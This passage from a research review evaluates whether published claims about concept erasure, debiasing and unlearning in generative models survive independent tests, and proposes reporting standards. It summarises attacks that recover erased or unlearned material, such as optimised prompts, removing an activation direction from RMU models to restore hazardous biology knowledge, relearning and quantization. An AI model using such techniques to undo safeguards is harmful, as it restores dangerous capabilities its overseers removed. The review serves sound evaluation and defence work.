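By this measure, UCE removed 63% of the concept's appearances on version 1.4 but only 5% on version 3. The results for CeFlune and SalUn held up. CeFlune removed 96% and 95%, and SalUn removed 84% and 89% with no loss in CLIP score. ConceptPrune's high rate on Stable Diffusion 3 is misleading because its images hardly matched their captions any more, and a model that can't draw anything properly will also fail to draw the erased concept. ESD had the same problem with Van Gogh, where it reached a 100% erasure rate but its CLIP score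 fell to 14.5.

### When competitors run the test

All of these comparisons come from teams promoting their own method. They know it well, choose the concepts and prompts, and have a strong incentive to keep adjusting it until it works. They usually run competing methods with default settings, and on a new architecture they also have to rebuild those methods, so a weak result may reflect the adaptation rather than the original method. UCE's 5% on Stable Diffusion 3, for example, comes from the CeFlune team's own adaptation.

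Two teams tested the same methods on the same checkpoint, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and got very different results for AEGIS, a method for erasing concepts. In the AEGIS paper, one type of optimised prompt brought back six erased concepts in 9% of cases on average. In the CeFlune paper, the same type of attack brought back the same six concepts in 72.5% of cases. The two papers used different prompts, and with another type of optimised prompt AEGIS did worse in its own paper (24%, compared with 10% in the CeFlune paper). But AEGIS also did badly in the CeFlune paper without any attack. Tench, a kind of fish, still appeared in 56% of images after AEGIS had erased it, compared with 68% before. In the AEGIS paper, even optimised prompts produced tench in only 6% to 20% of cases.

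A reasonable test setup can put a competing method at a disadvantage, as happened with AdvUnlearn. Its developers recommend editing the text encoder, but the AEGIS team made every method edit the image network to make the comparison even. Optimised prompts then brought back concepts AdvUnlearn had erased in 46% of cases on average, compared with 26% in the CeFlune paper.

Results that go against a team's interest deserve more trust. Lee, Kim and Hwang report that concept ablation resisted all the prompts in their FLUX test better than their own HiRM-R did. They also had little stake in how ESD, concept ablation and UCE ranked against each other, although their adaptations could still have affected the order. UCE's weakness on newer architectures is better supported than most findings here, because two teams saw it on different models.

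### Debiasing language models

In an early comparison across language models, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy applied five debiasing techniques to GPT-2, BERT and two relatives of BERT (*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models*, 2022). The gains were weaker and less consistent than the original papers had suggested, especially for biases other than gender. Better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, so it was hard to tell whether a technique had reduced bias or just damaged the model. Self-Debiasing (2021) did best. The same problems appear in later models.

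Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one kind of bias affects others. They applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Logit steering subtracts a bias direction from the activations at a single layer, and activation patching does so at the last five layers. BiasEdit changes some of the weights, and the fourth technique adds a fairness instruction to the prompt. They aimed each technique at gender, race, religion and profession in turn and measured all four biases each time, which gave 160 experiments and 640 measurements.

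Their benchmark, StereoSet, offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation of a sentence. The stereotype score $SS$ is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more probable than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language score $LMS$ is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of those two to the unrelated one. The combined score is

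$$\text{ICAT}=LMS\times\frac{\min(SS,\,100-SS)}{50}$$

A model with $LMS=90$ and $SS=60$ has a combined score of 72. If debiasing brings $SS$ to a perfect 50 but lowers $LMS$ to 70, the combined score falls to 70.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 33 of 160 experiments (20.6%). For untargeted biases, it worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 measurements (31.5%), compared with the roughly 12 that chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. When the techniques targeted race, for example, the score for profession fell by 3.2 points on average.

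The results are similar for the stereotype score alone. It fell for the targeted bias in 72.5% of experiments with BiasEdit, 45% with the fairness instruction, 42.5% with activation patching and 35% with logit steering. In total, it fell in 78 of 160 experiments, about as many as expected if the techniques moved the score at random. Only BiasEdit did clearly better than chance, and its lead may be inflated because the researchers apparently trained it on StereoSet examples that they also used for scoring.

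Chand and colleagues argue that the spillover occurs because models store gender, race, religion and profession in overlapping ways. Their data fit this explanation, but also fit general damage to the models, since language scores fell in seven of the ten models and smaller models tended to lose more. Removing a random direction of the same size would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also applied the techniques at fixed layers with fixed strength, so some failures might disappear with tuning. The results for religion rest on only 78 examples, so a single changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. StereoSet also has known flaws, including examples that don't describe real stereotypes.

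Even so, the study is a fairer test than the image comparisons in one respect, because the researchers were not promoting a competing debiasing method. It gives good evidence that these techniques don't work reliably when the same setup is used on different models, and that measuring only the targeted bias can miss harm elsewhere.

Some results do carry over. *Self-Debias* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2021 method, tested its training method on a second model, and the result agreed with the first. This is evidence that the method isn't tied to one checkpoint, but it doesn't replace an independent rerun, since the same team ran both tests.

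### Recovering unlearned knowledge from a second model

A failure can carry over as well. Arditi and Chughtai had recovered knowledge from a Zephyr model edited with RMU, which scrambles the activations for a dangerous subject. They did this by removing from the activations a direction that separated the edited model from the original. An informal repeat on Llama-3-8B-Instruct got a similar result. The original model answered 73.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly and the RMU model 28.0%. Removing the direction raised this to 53.9%, which is 57% of the lost accuracy:

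$$\frac{53.9-28.0}{73.2-28.0}=0.57$$

General knowledge stayed about the same, and removing random directions had no comparable effect. The figure comes from the best of several settings, so it is probably somewhat too high. In a small sample of answers that changed after the direction was removed, only 40% came with reasoning that supported the correct option. The repeat confirms that RMU leaves recoverable knowledge in a second model family, but multiple-choice accuracy overstates how much of it the model can use.

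## Estimating how often claims hold up

A search in December 2026 found no study that gives the share of published claims about debiasing, concept erasure or unlearning in generative models that hold up when checked. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) audits 263 released checkpoints, but these use batch normalization, which is common in image classifiers and rare in language models. In the undated *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founder of a planned replication team writes that nobody has systematically verified empirical AI safety papers. The best available substitute is a count of the cases described so far.

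### Twelve claims and five kinds of test

The table below has a row for each developer claim whose wording or figures can be compared with another team's results. Developers' own follow-up tests don't count, so JensUn and HiRM have no row. FairCLIP is left out because it doesn't generate anything. Including it would have added a failed rerun. The table also omits methods known mainly from other teams' comparisons, some of which would have added failures (ELM with new prompts) and others successes (SalUn on Stable Diffusion 3).

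The coding rule starts with a mitigation's effect, which is how far it moves the result from the untreated model's level towards the goal. The goal may be no images of the target, an even split between groups, or accuracy no better than guessing.

- **Held:** at least 90% of the effect survived the test, and the model kept its other abilities. A rerun counts as held if the published comparison came out the same way.
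- **Failed:** less than half of the effect survived, or a rerun reversed the comparison. A claim of complete removal fails on any clear recovery.
- **Partly held:** the result lay in between, concepts or measures disagreed, or testers found clear failures without showing how common they were.

The claim for RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, held, partly held or failed depending on the test. With the most effective prompt change, Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions was 27.4%, compared with 66.3% before unlearning and 25% for guessing. The surviving share is $(66.3-27.4)/(66.3-25)=94\%$, so the claim held. The share was 77% when models answered freely, so the claim partly held, and 40% after testers removed one direction from the activations of a Llama model, so the claim failed.

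In the table, a dash means nobody tested the claim in that way. "R" marks results that come only from teams promoting a rival method. A dagger marks a recovery that went beyond what the developers promised, so it doesn't count against them.

| Published claim | Rerun | Measurement | New prompts | Recovery | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation: no target when the prompt names it | held | – | partly held | – † | partly held (R) |
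| ESD: permanent removal, even against users with the weights | – | – | partly held | failed | partly held (R) |
| UCE: artists' styles gone from outputs and weights | – | – | failed | failed | failed (R) |
| AEGIS: erased concepts resist optimised prompts | – | – | partly held (R) | partly held (R) | – |
| ITI-GEN: even split for one attribute | held | partly held | partly held | – | – |
| ITI-GEN: even split for several attributes at once | failed | – | – | – | – |
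| Fine-tuning for fairness: balanced groups | held | – | partly held | – | – |
| Self-Debiasing (2021): less toxic and stereotyped text | – | – | partly held | – | partly held |
| NPO: close to a retrained model on TOFU | – | failed | partly held | – † | – |
| RMU: hazardous knowledge resists recovery | – | partly held | held | failed | failed |
| TAR: safeguards survive hundreds of training steps | – | – | partly held | failed | failed |
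| MDU: better balance of forgetting and retaining than rivals | failed (R) | – | – | – | – |
| **Held / partly held / failed** | 3 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 / 1 | 1 / 8 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 3 |

Testers filled 29 of the 60 cells, coding 4 results as held, 14 as partly held and 11 as failed. Claims held up best when testers repeated the original experiment. With new prompts, most mitigations kept only part of their effect or kept it for only some concepts. No claim fully withstood a recovery test, and six of seven failed if the two dagger cases are counted.

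*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that tested five erasure methods, found a similar pattern with new prompts. Most methods did noticeably worse when the prompt only implied the concept. It also found that erasure made the models draw more men and more white people, to varying degrees. The table doesn't include this side effect because it covers only whether each claim met its own goal.

The four successes in 29 results can't be read as a replication rate, because a claim that faces more tests has more chances to fail. If each test had an independent 38% chance of failure (11 in 29), a claim facing four tests would fail at least one 85% of the time. RMU faced four tests and MDU only one. The counts also depend on how the table divides claims into rows. ITI-GEN's rerun covered five claims, which the table condenses into two rows. Giving each claim its own row would raise the share of successful reruns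 from three in five to six in eight. With only five reruns, even a random sample would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

### Which claims get tested

The twelve claims are far from a random sample, because researchers test methods they have heard of and can run. Wang and colleagues, for example, built their comparison of thirteen erasure methods on a public checkpoint, public captions and released autoencoder features. Methods without public code rarely enter such comparisons. If developers tend to withhold code when their results are fragile, the table overstates how often claims hold up.

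Replicators may also pick claims that they already doubt. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* describes a team that plans to choose papers by five criteria, including influence, cost and whether a paper seems unlikely to replicate. These criteria make sense for finding errors, but the failure rate among papers chosen this way would be too high for the field as a whole. The team's founder still expects most replications to find no more than two extremely minor issues, and thinks that influential papers are rarely plain wrong but often leave out part of the story. The 14 results coded as partly held fit the view that papers leave out part of the story better than the expectation of extremely minor issues.

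Failures are probably easier to publish too, because a failed test can motivate a new method or benchmark, while a successful rerun gives its authors little to announce. Let $h$ be the true share of claims that hold, and suppose that a failure is $k$ times as likely to be published as a success. The share of successes in the literature is then

$$\frac{h}{h+k(1-h)}$$

If half of all claims hold and failed tests are three times as likely to be published as successful ones ($k=3$), only a quarter of published tests report success. The value of $k$ is unknown, and we found no evidence that it is above 1 for these mitigations. Refutations also face obstacles to publication. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues for giving them a dedicated place, which suggests that conferences do not already welcome them.

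Tests by competing developers can favor the developers' own methods, a distortion already seen in the comparisons on newer image models. *Finding DoRI* (2025) compared its new method for stopping image models from copying training pictures with ESD and concept ablation. Both older methods reduced copying, but less than the new one did. The gap was largest when the testers searched for input embeddings that would bring the pictures back. The result may well be correct, but the test suited the new method best. That method uses adversarial fine-tuning, which prepares it for this kind of attack, whereas ESD was designed to erase concepts, not individual pictures.

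Six of the 29 results in the table come only from rivals, and none of the six is a success. But leaving them out changes little, since 4 of the other 23 held, 10 partly held and 9 failed. Bias from rivals matters most in the column for other models, where three of the six results depend on rivals.

Many claims may never face an independent test at all. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None of them cited any outside check of its main claim, whether a repeat of the experiments by another team, an audit or an attempt by outsiders to break the method. To see what zero out of ten allows, suppose that a share $p$ of all such papers cite one. The chance of finding none in ten is $(1-p)^{10}$, and this falls to 5% when

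$$p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx0.26$$

None of the ten sampled papers cited an independent check, so the true share that do could be as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. Navaie's figure of 27.8% is the upper end of a two-sided interval calculated by another method. If one paper in ten cited an independent check, a sample of ten would contain none 35% of the time. The full study will code at least 30 papers, and finding none in 30 would lower the bound to about 10%.

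The calculation assumes that the ten papers are a random sample and that the coding is correct, although Navaie coded them alone. The papers covered training from human feedback, red-teaming, interpretability and robustness, not the mitigations in the table. The measure also misses most replications by design, because independent teams usually test a claim after publication, when the original paper can no longer cite them. The pilot suggests that few alignment papers have had an outside check by the time they are published, but it can't show how many get one later.

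### Rates from other fields

Larger studies of reproducibility exist for machine learning in general. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu et al., 2026) describes an AI system that reads a paper, lists experiments to repeat and runs them. The system drew up 167 plans for ten papers selected as orals or spotlights at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Of the 132 plans it managed to run, 19 (14.4%) matched the published number.

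This doesn't mean that 86% of the results were wrong, because the system counts partial matches separately, as warnings, and its "error" category combines crashes with numbers that differ. The 167 plans also come from only ten papers, so one badly documented code release can make many of them fail. The match rate also depends on whether it is calculated from all plans or only those that ran. For ten papers written by AI, only 18 of 86 plans ran, but 13 of those matched. That is 72% of the plans that ran, compared with 14% for the ICML papers, but as a share of all plans the two groups are close, at 15% and 11%.

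*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Olszewski and colleagues of 744 papers on AI in security, published between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 of the papers came with code or other artifacts. The reviewers got 46% of these to run, and 20% of the repositories they tested gave the published results. If the 20% refers to all 298, the reviewers reproduced the results of about 60 papers, or 8% of the 744.

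Neither figure can be applied to the mitigations in the table. Both studies check whether code reproduces a published number, not whether the claim is true. In the ITI-GEN rerun, comparing the automatic scores for moustaches would have shown a failure, although the claim held when people labelled the images. A number can also be reproduced when the claim is wrong, since code that selects a model on the test set will give the same inflated score every time. Neither study tested new prompts, recovery or other models, where most of the failures in the table occurred.

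The security papers also go back to 2013, and old code often stops running when the software it depends on changes. For the ICML papers, rerun success depends heavily on what the developers released. Across all 40 papers in the PaperDoctor study, 11.3% of the reruns that required training passed, compared with 39.0% of those that only ran an existing model. Most erasure and unlearning methods involve training, so a rerun that starts from the edited checkpoint should succeed more often than one that has to recreate it.

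Other counts vary just as widely. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original authors' code. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports on a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 participants used AI agents to check 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%) and verified at least one claim in 51%. The second figure is about four times the first because it requires only one claim in a paper to hold, rather than all of them. Readers therefore can't interpret a replication rate without knowing what it counts and what qualifies as success.

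### What AI agents change

Agents make reruns much faster. The review by Olszewski and colleagues took more than eight person-years. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five people reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long on average. The real difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. On a set of 39 tasks with released code that was known to run, the best agents got between 97% and 100% right.

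AI agents do much worse when nobody has checked the code beforehand or when parts are missing. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, each with one result to reproduce and a limit on computing time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, reproduced 41% of the results when code, data and weights were all available, 27% when it had to train the model itself and 12% when it had to write the code. Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better without code, at 15%. Many of these failures were due to the agents rather than the papers. Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of the allowed computing time, and in 63 of the 400 runs the agent wrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger agents may do better.

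*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Faraday, trained specifically for replication. By the team's own scoring, it beat two leading coding agents on most tasks. But it failed in several cases where the researchers are confident the original result was sound, and they warn against treating its failures as evidence against a paper. Each task allowed 60 minutes on one-seventh of a data-centre chip, often for a scaled-down version of the experiment, whereas repeating the ITI-GEN study took up to 20 hours on a whole chip.

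How much an agent's failure says about a claim depends on how often the agent succeeds with sound claims. Suppose that 70% of claims are sound and that an agent reproduces 5% of unsound ones by mistake. If it reproduces 41% of sound claims, then after a failure the probability that the claim is sound is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.59}{0.7\times0.59+0.3\times0.95}\approx0.59$$

The failure lowers the probability only from 70% to 59%, while a success raises it to 95%. If the agent reproduced 97% of sound claims, a failure would lower the probability to about 7%. The 70% and 5% are invented, but the asymmetry holds for any agent that often fails to reproduce sound claims. So for now, agents are better at confirming claims than refuting them.

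Their verdicts can also conflict. In the ICML event, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some claimed refutations turned out to be wrong. According to a discussion post on Hugging Face, which hosted the event, 405 claims received both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict, although the same language model had judged every report. But the event also exposed real errors, including a loss function that differed between theory and code and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens. The FairCLIP and MDU reruns revealed the same kinds of problem.

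People also disagree about replications. When Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank the same replication attempts, the rank correlation between two experts was only 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings. A second person coding the table of twelve claims would probably move several entries into or out of "partly held".

Cheaper reruns could fix the selection problem, because a team could draw papers at random instead of waiting for someone to doubt them. The team would need about 96 claims to estimate a rate near one half to within ten percentage points. Salunkhe and colleagues capped each paper at 96 hours on an H100 chip, which they price at $2 an hour. At that rate, chip time for 96 papers would cost at most about $18,000. They also fixed the target result and the standard of success before any agent started, which prevents testers from changing the standard afterwards. Checking the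 agents' failures by hand would cost more than the chips, and a study of mitigations would need further runs for new prompts, recovery and other models.

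## What a paper should report

Most failures in the table of twelve claims appeared in tests that the developers could have run before publishing. For each kind of failure, a paper could report something that shows readers the weakness at once or lets them test for it without rebuilding the experiment. The table in this section lists ten such items, with a rough estimate of what each requires for one concept or one forget set.

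| What to report | Known case it would have exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and scope of the claim | ESD: a promise of permanent removal that rested on tests with prompts | An hour of writing |
| Exact checkpoint and code version | MDU: no starting model, so a rerun needed 250,000 training steps first | Storage and half a day of tidying |
| Every seed, with an interval | Gradient ascent on TOFU: single seeds covered nearly the full range of outcomes | Five runs instead of one |
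| A frozen classifier with measured error rates | ITI-GEN: CLIP and people disagreed about at least 74 of 208 images | Two hours of labelling |
| Raw outputs | UDDIA: its developers copied rivals' scores from an older version of Perspective | A few gigabytes |
| Results on prompts held back from tuning | UCE: artists' styles still appeared in 36.3% of images | A day of writing and another round of images |
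| Damage to neighbouring abilities | Receler: one banana in ten images after the erasure of Pikachu | Another round of images |
| A recovery test with stated access and budget | RMU: five examples from the retain set restored 95% of the accuracy above guessing | Minutes for rounding, hours for relearning |
| A second model family | UCE: 63% of a concept's appearances removed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 5% on version 3 | Days or weeks |
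| Negative results | ITI-GEN: no bald women | An hour, if the records exist |

### The claim, the runs and the measurement

A testable claim names the model, the prompts, the tester's access and a numerical limit. For example: "When a prompt contains the word 'church', the edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates a church in fewer than 5% of images." The ESD claim that failed most clearly took up half a sentence of the paper's abstract and could have been left out.

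Authors should report the checkpoint's file hash (a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) and release the edited model. This would help with disputes such as the one over AEGIS, where two teams got very different results from the same starting model. Running both teams' prompts on one edited checkpoint would show whether the gap came from the model or the prompts.

Five seeds are much better than three because they halve the uncertainty in the average result. If results vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, a 95% interval extends $4.30\,s/\sqrt3=2.48\,s$ on either side of the average with three seeds, and $2.78\,s/\sqrt5=1.24\,s$ with five. A paper should also report the result for each seed, because an average can hide a seed on which the method failed.

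If the classifier's sensitivity for a group is near 65%, people have to label about 350 images of that group to measure it to within five percentage points. Doing this for two groups, before and after the mitigation, takes 1,400 labels, or about two hours at five seconds each. Authors should keep every image or text they scored, with its prompt and seed. After Perspective closes, stored texts will be the only link between old toxicity results and new ones. If nudity or copyrighted text prevents authors from publishing their outputs, they can deposit them with restricted access.

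### Whole trade-off curves

Most debiasing and erasure methods have a strength setting, and authors usually report results for one value of it. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs* (Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü, 2025) measured 50 settings for each of three systems: the debiasing methods Fair Diffusion and DeCoDi, and FLUX-dev without debiasing. A setting is *dominated* if another is at least as good on both fairness and usefulness and better on at least one. Undominated settings form the *Pareto frontier*.

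The team measured usefulness with the CLIP score and gender balance with normalised entropy. If the rarer gender appears in a share $p$ of the images, this is

$$F=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

so an even split scores 1 and a single gender scores 0. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

| Setting | CLIP score | Gender balance | Rarer gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, default | 0.230 | 0.09 | 1% |
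| Fair Diffusion, tuned | 0.234 | 0.946 | 36% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, default | 0.236 | 0.06 | under 1% |
| DeCoDi, tuned | 0.238 | 0.701 | 19% |
| FLUX-dev, default | 0.225 | 0 | 0% |
| FLUX-dev, tuned | 0.229 | 0.242 | 4% |

All three defaults did worse on both measures. Fair Diffusion is built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DeCoDi on Stable Diffusion XL, so for both, a debiased version did better than the same model without debiasing. Reporting a single setting would have hidden how much freedom the developers had. DeCoDi's frontier runs from the rarer gender at 7% with a CLIP score of 0.240 to an almost even split with a score of 0.225, and an author could publish either end.

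The gains in balance are far too large to be chance, but the gains in CLIP score are tiny, lack uncertainty intervals, and come from comparing the best of 50 settings with a single default. The paper overstates one result when it says that DeCoDi's entire frontier dominates the Stable Diffusion XL default, because three of the six frontier settings have lower CLIP scores than the default. Bochernitsan and colleagues add that DeCoDi's images often looked distorted or cartoonish, so a higher CLIP score did not mean a better picture. The study used only one prompt, "The face of a nurse", and an AI model assigned the genders.

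These weaknesses limit what the study shows about the methods, but they don't weaken the case for reporting curves. Each curve took 5,000 images, or a little over four hours of computing at three seconds per image. For erasure, the equivalent curve would plot how often the target concept still appears against how many neighbouring concepts the model can still generate.

### A recovery budget that others can match

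A recovery result is hard to interpret unless the paper states the resources used to get it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a framework for unlearning in models that take both images and text, describes what testers should report. For relearning, they should give the number of examples and training steps, the learning rate and which weights they train. For optimised prompts, they should give their access to the model and the number of queries and restarts. For quantization, they should name the rounding method and any data used to calibrate it. The test questions must not appear in the relearning data.

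A comparison model that never trained on the forget set gets the same budget, which fits Feng and Xu's principle of adding as little information as possible. If $A$ is accuracy on the forgotten facts, the comparison amounts to

$$E=\big(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{unlearned}}-\big(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{never trained}}$$

Suppose relearning raises the unlearned model from 30% to 55% and the comparison model from 28% to 40%. Then 12 of the 25 points could come from the relearning data, and the other 13 are evidence of retained knowledge. Repeating the test with several relearning budgets shows how much relearning it takes to recover the knowledge.

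Chen and colleagues don't fully follow their own protocol, as they omit the budget of their relearning runs and give no intervals. There was also little knowledge to recover in their main experiment. Before unlearning, the trained model correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks about the people it was meant to forget, while a comparison model that had never trained on them filled in 12.5%. The gap was larger in the average probability of the correct answer, at 0.50 against 0.25. After relearning, the two models' forgetting scores were 0.759 and 0.760. Before using a recovery test on an unlearned model, authors should therefore show that it can distinguish a model that knows the facts from one that doesn't.

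Papers should also report damage to general ability alongside recovery. The two methods with the best robustness scores, gradient ascent (0.881) and SMFA (0.778), both scored zero on six of seven tests of general ability, so their robustness may partly reflect this damage.

A paper should also report how many settings it tried for each method. Chen and colleagues tried 150 in total, but only three for gradient ascent and 27 for NPO, and they picked the best settings on the same data they used for the reported forgetting and general-ability scores. As with FairCLIP, this can inflate the winning scores by chance. If all settings are equally good, the expected inflation is about two standard deviations for the best of 27 and 0.85 for the best of three. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be optimistic. Scoring the chosen settings on a held-back set of prompts or questions removes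 this bias, but they kept only the recovery tests out of the selection.

### What existing rules require

Some of these items are already compulsory. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack a completed checklist. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. NeurIPS says the checklist covers reproducibility, transparency, ethics and social impact. In the version printed in NeurIPS papers, the questions cover whether the abstract matches the results, how the authors chose their settings, what their error bars measure and how much computing they used. Authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed experiments left out of the paper.

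These questions cover the claim's scope and the variation between runs fairly well. They do not cover a classifier's error rates, stored outputs, held-back prompts, damage to neighbouring concepts, a recovery test or a second model family. In the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, the organisers encourage but don't require authors to submit code, and they tell reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. This protects honest authors, but it also lets them admit to a gap and leave it open. Authors can now label a paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, although the organisers expect the bar for these to be high. A list of failed settings will still have to go into the appendix of an ordinary paper.

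Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects that the NeurIPS checklist makes authors explain the assumptions behind their error bars but lets them withhold their code. Recht says this is because many papers come from private companies. Error bars can't reveal the kind of mistake found in FairCLIP, where the code computed a different score from the one in the paper. NeurIPS does require some reasonable way to reproduce the results, which can be a detailed description, but descriptions can also be wrong, as the UCE paper's description of ESD-u was.

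*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has a more useful rule about claims. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, authors whose evidence falls short can run more experiments or reduce the claim. The journal does not require novelty, but reviewers may still reject a class project that only reruns published experiments. A systematic study of a method's robustness can qualify. Under TMLR's reviewer guidelines, the reproducibility certificate also requires more than simple verification.

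This encourages replicators to add new prompts and baselines, as the ITI-GEN team did. It also makes it hard to publish a rerun that only confirms the original result, which adds to any bias towards failures. The same filter applies to the new NeurIPS reproducibility track, which the *MLRC 2026* announcement limits to papers that TMLR has already accepted.

Shared toolkits help with the code, though not with deciding how strongly to word a claim. *How to Make Reproducible Research in Machine Unlearning with ERASURE* (D'Angelo, Savelli and colleagues, 2025) presents a single framework of common unlearning methods, metrics and datasets, much as OpenUnlearning does for language models. If two papers use the same toolkit, differences between their results are less likely to come from how each team reimplemented a method. But a mistake in the shared code affects both papers, so agreement between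 them is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate implementations.

### Does better reporting help?

Nobody seems to have compared how often claims hold up in papers with and without these items, which would be the best test. The closest evidence concerns whether AI agents can repeat experiments. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing papers with structured files that hold the claims, code, settings, raw results and failed attempts. They first checked 23 machine-learning papers for 8,921 details that experts considered necessary for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these details, and missing training settings made up 26.2% of the gaps.

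They then gave agents 150 tasks from 15 papers. Agents with the structured files completed 64.4% of the work, weighted by difficulty, compared with 57.4% for agents with the paper and its code repository. The gain was 4.9 points on easy tasks and 8.5 on hard ones. Agents with the structured files did better on eight papers, tied on five and did worse on two. If the ties are left out, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

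Liu and colleagues also built the files partly from expert grading rubrics, which contain settings missing from the papers, and the other agents never saw those rubrics. The experiment therefore supports supplying the missing details, but it can't show that the file structure itself helps. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the papers covered machine learning in general. Completing an experiment also doesn't show that a mitigation works under new prompts or recovery tests.

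Records of failed attempts save time, but they can also narrow the search. On five open-ended research tasks, agents with such records always made a useful first move sooner but finished ahead on only three. On the other two, the agent stayed with recorded ideas while its competitor found a better approach. An older, weaker model did better with the records on both of those tasks.

### Cost, routine answers and misuse

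Most of the ten items need little computing, though small groups may object that ten is too many. Five runs of concept ablation take about 25 minutes, and rounding a language model's weights needs no training. Testing a second model family takes a lot of computing, but authors can skip it if they limit the claim to the model they tested. Richer groups would still have an advantage because they can test more models and make broader claims, which reviewers may prefer. To correct this, reviewers would have to treat a narrow, well-tested claim as a strength, which a reporting form cannot make them do.

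Another objection is that authors fill in checklists by rote. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an erasure method that edits the prompt's embedding, has a NeurIPS checklist that shows how this can happen. The researchers answered "yes" to the question about statistical significance and cited one test on 380 adversarial prompts. Under the guidelines, authors should provide such evidence at least for the experiments behind the main claims, and the abstract also includes claims of better results for objects, explicit content, styles and celebrities. The answer is defensible under a yes-or-no format, but readers can't learn from it how uncertain those other results are. If a form has a place for the five seeds' results, readers can easily see when they are missing.

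Software could check parts of such a form. Liu and colleagues planted 115 errors in structured files, and an AI auditor found 95, including every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment. It found only 5 of the 23 experiments that weren't linked to a real claim, and it rounded its overall grade up past the acceptance threshold for 17 of 23 files. Such a tool is better for listing problems than for deciding whether a paper passes. Papers still need outside tests, which rarely exist at publication, judging by the pilot in which none of ten alignment papers cited one.

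The most serious objection is that a detailed recovery test can help someone undo a safeguard, particularly if a paper prints a working prompt for a public service. NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. That works when the owner can repair the system, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In both cases, authors can publish the test's access, budget, control and success rate, and share the optimised prompts or training data only with vetted testers. This slows independent checking, but leaving out the test would be worse, because a developer might then release a model without knowing that ordinary rounding of its weights brings the forgotten text back.

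### A completed report for an invented paper

The following report is invented, including the method, BeaconCut, and all the numbers. The recovery result doesn't contradict BeaconCut's developers, who claim only suppression on one model, but it would matter to anyone thinking of releasing the edited weights.

| Item | Invented report for BeaconCut, which erases lighthouses |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a prompt contains the word "lighthouse", the edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws one in fewer than 5% of images. We do not claim to remove lighthouses from the weights. |
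| Checkpoint and code | Stable Diffusion 1.5, with file hash; code version 1.2. We release all five edited models. |
| Seeds | Lighthouses detected in 2.0%, 2.5%, 3.0%, 3.75% and 4.25% of images, 400 images per seed. Average 3.1%, 95% interval 2.0% to 4.2%. Unedited model: 96%. |
| Classifier | One fixed detector. It found 282 of 300 lighthouses that people had labelled and gave 4 false alarms in 400 other images. Corrected average: 2.3%. |
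| Raw outputs | We archive every image with its prompt, seed and detector score. |
| Held-back prompts | We tuned on 40 prompts and wrote 100 others before the first edit. All rates above come from those 100. On the tuning prompts, the rate was 1.2%. |
| Neighbours | Windmills, chimneys and water towers appear in 71% of images that ask for them, down from 90%. Unrelated objects: 93%, down from 94%. |
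| Recovery test | Access: full weights. Budget: 20 images, 100 training steps, learning rate 0.00001, cross-attention weights only. Lighthouses returned in 64% of images. The same budget taught the unedited model an invented object in 12% of images, so much of the concept probably remained. |
| Second model family | Stable Diffusion 3: lighthouses in 41% of images with the same settings and 12% after retuning on other concepts. Our claim does not cover this model. |
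| Negative results | Descriptions without the word "lighthouse" still produce one in 31% of images. Erasing the broader class "tower" failed. Of 60 settings, 14 produced broken images. Computing: 70 GPU-hours, 45 of them on settings we rejected. |
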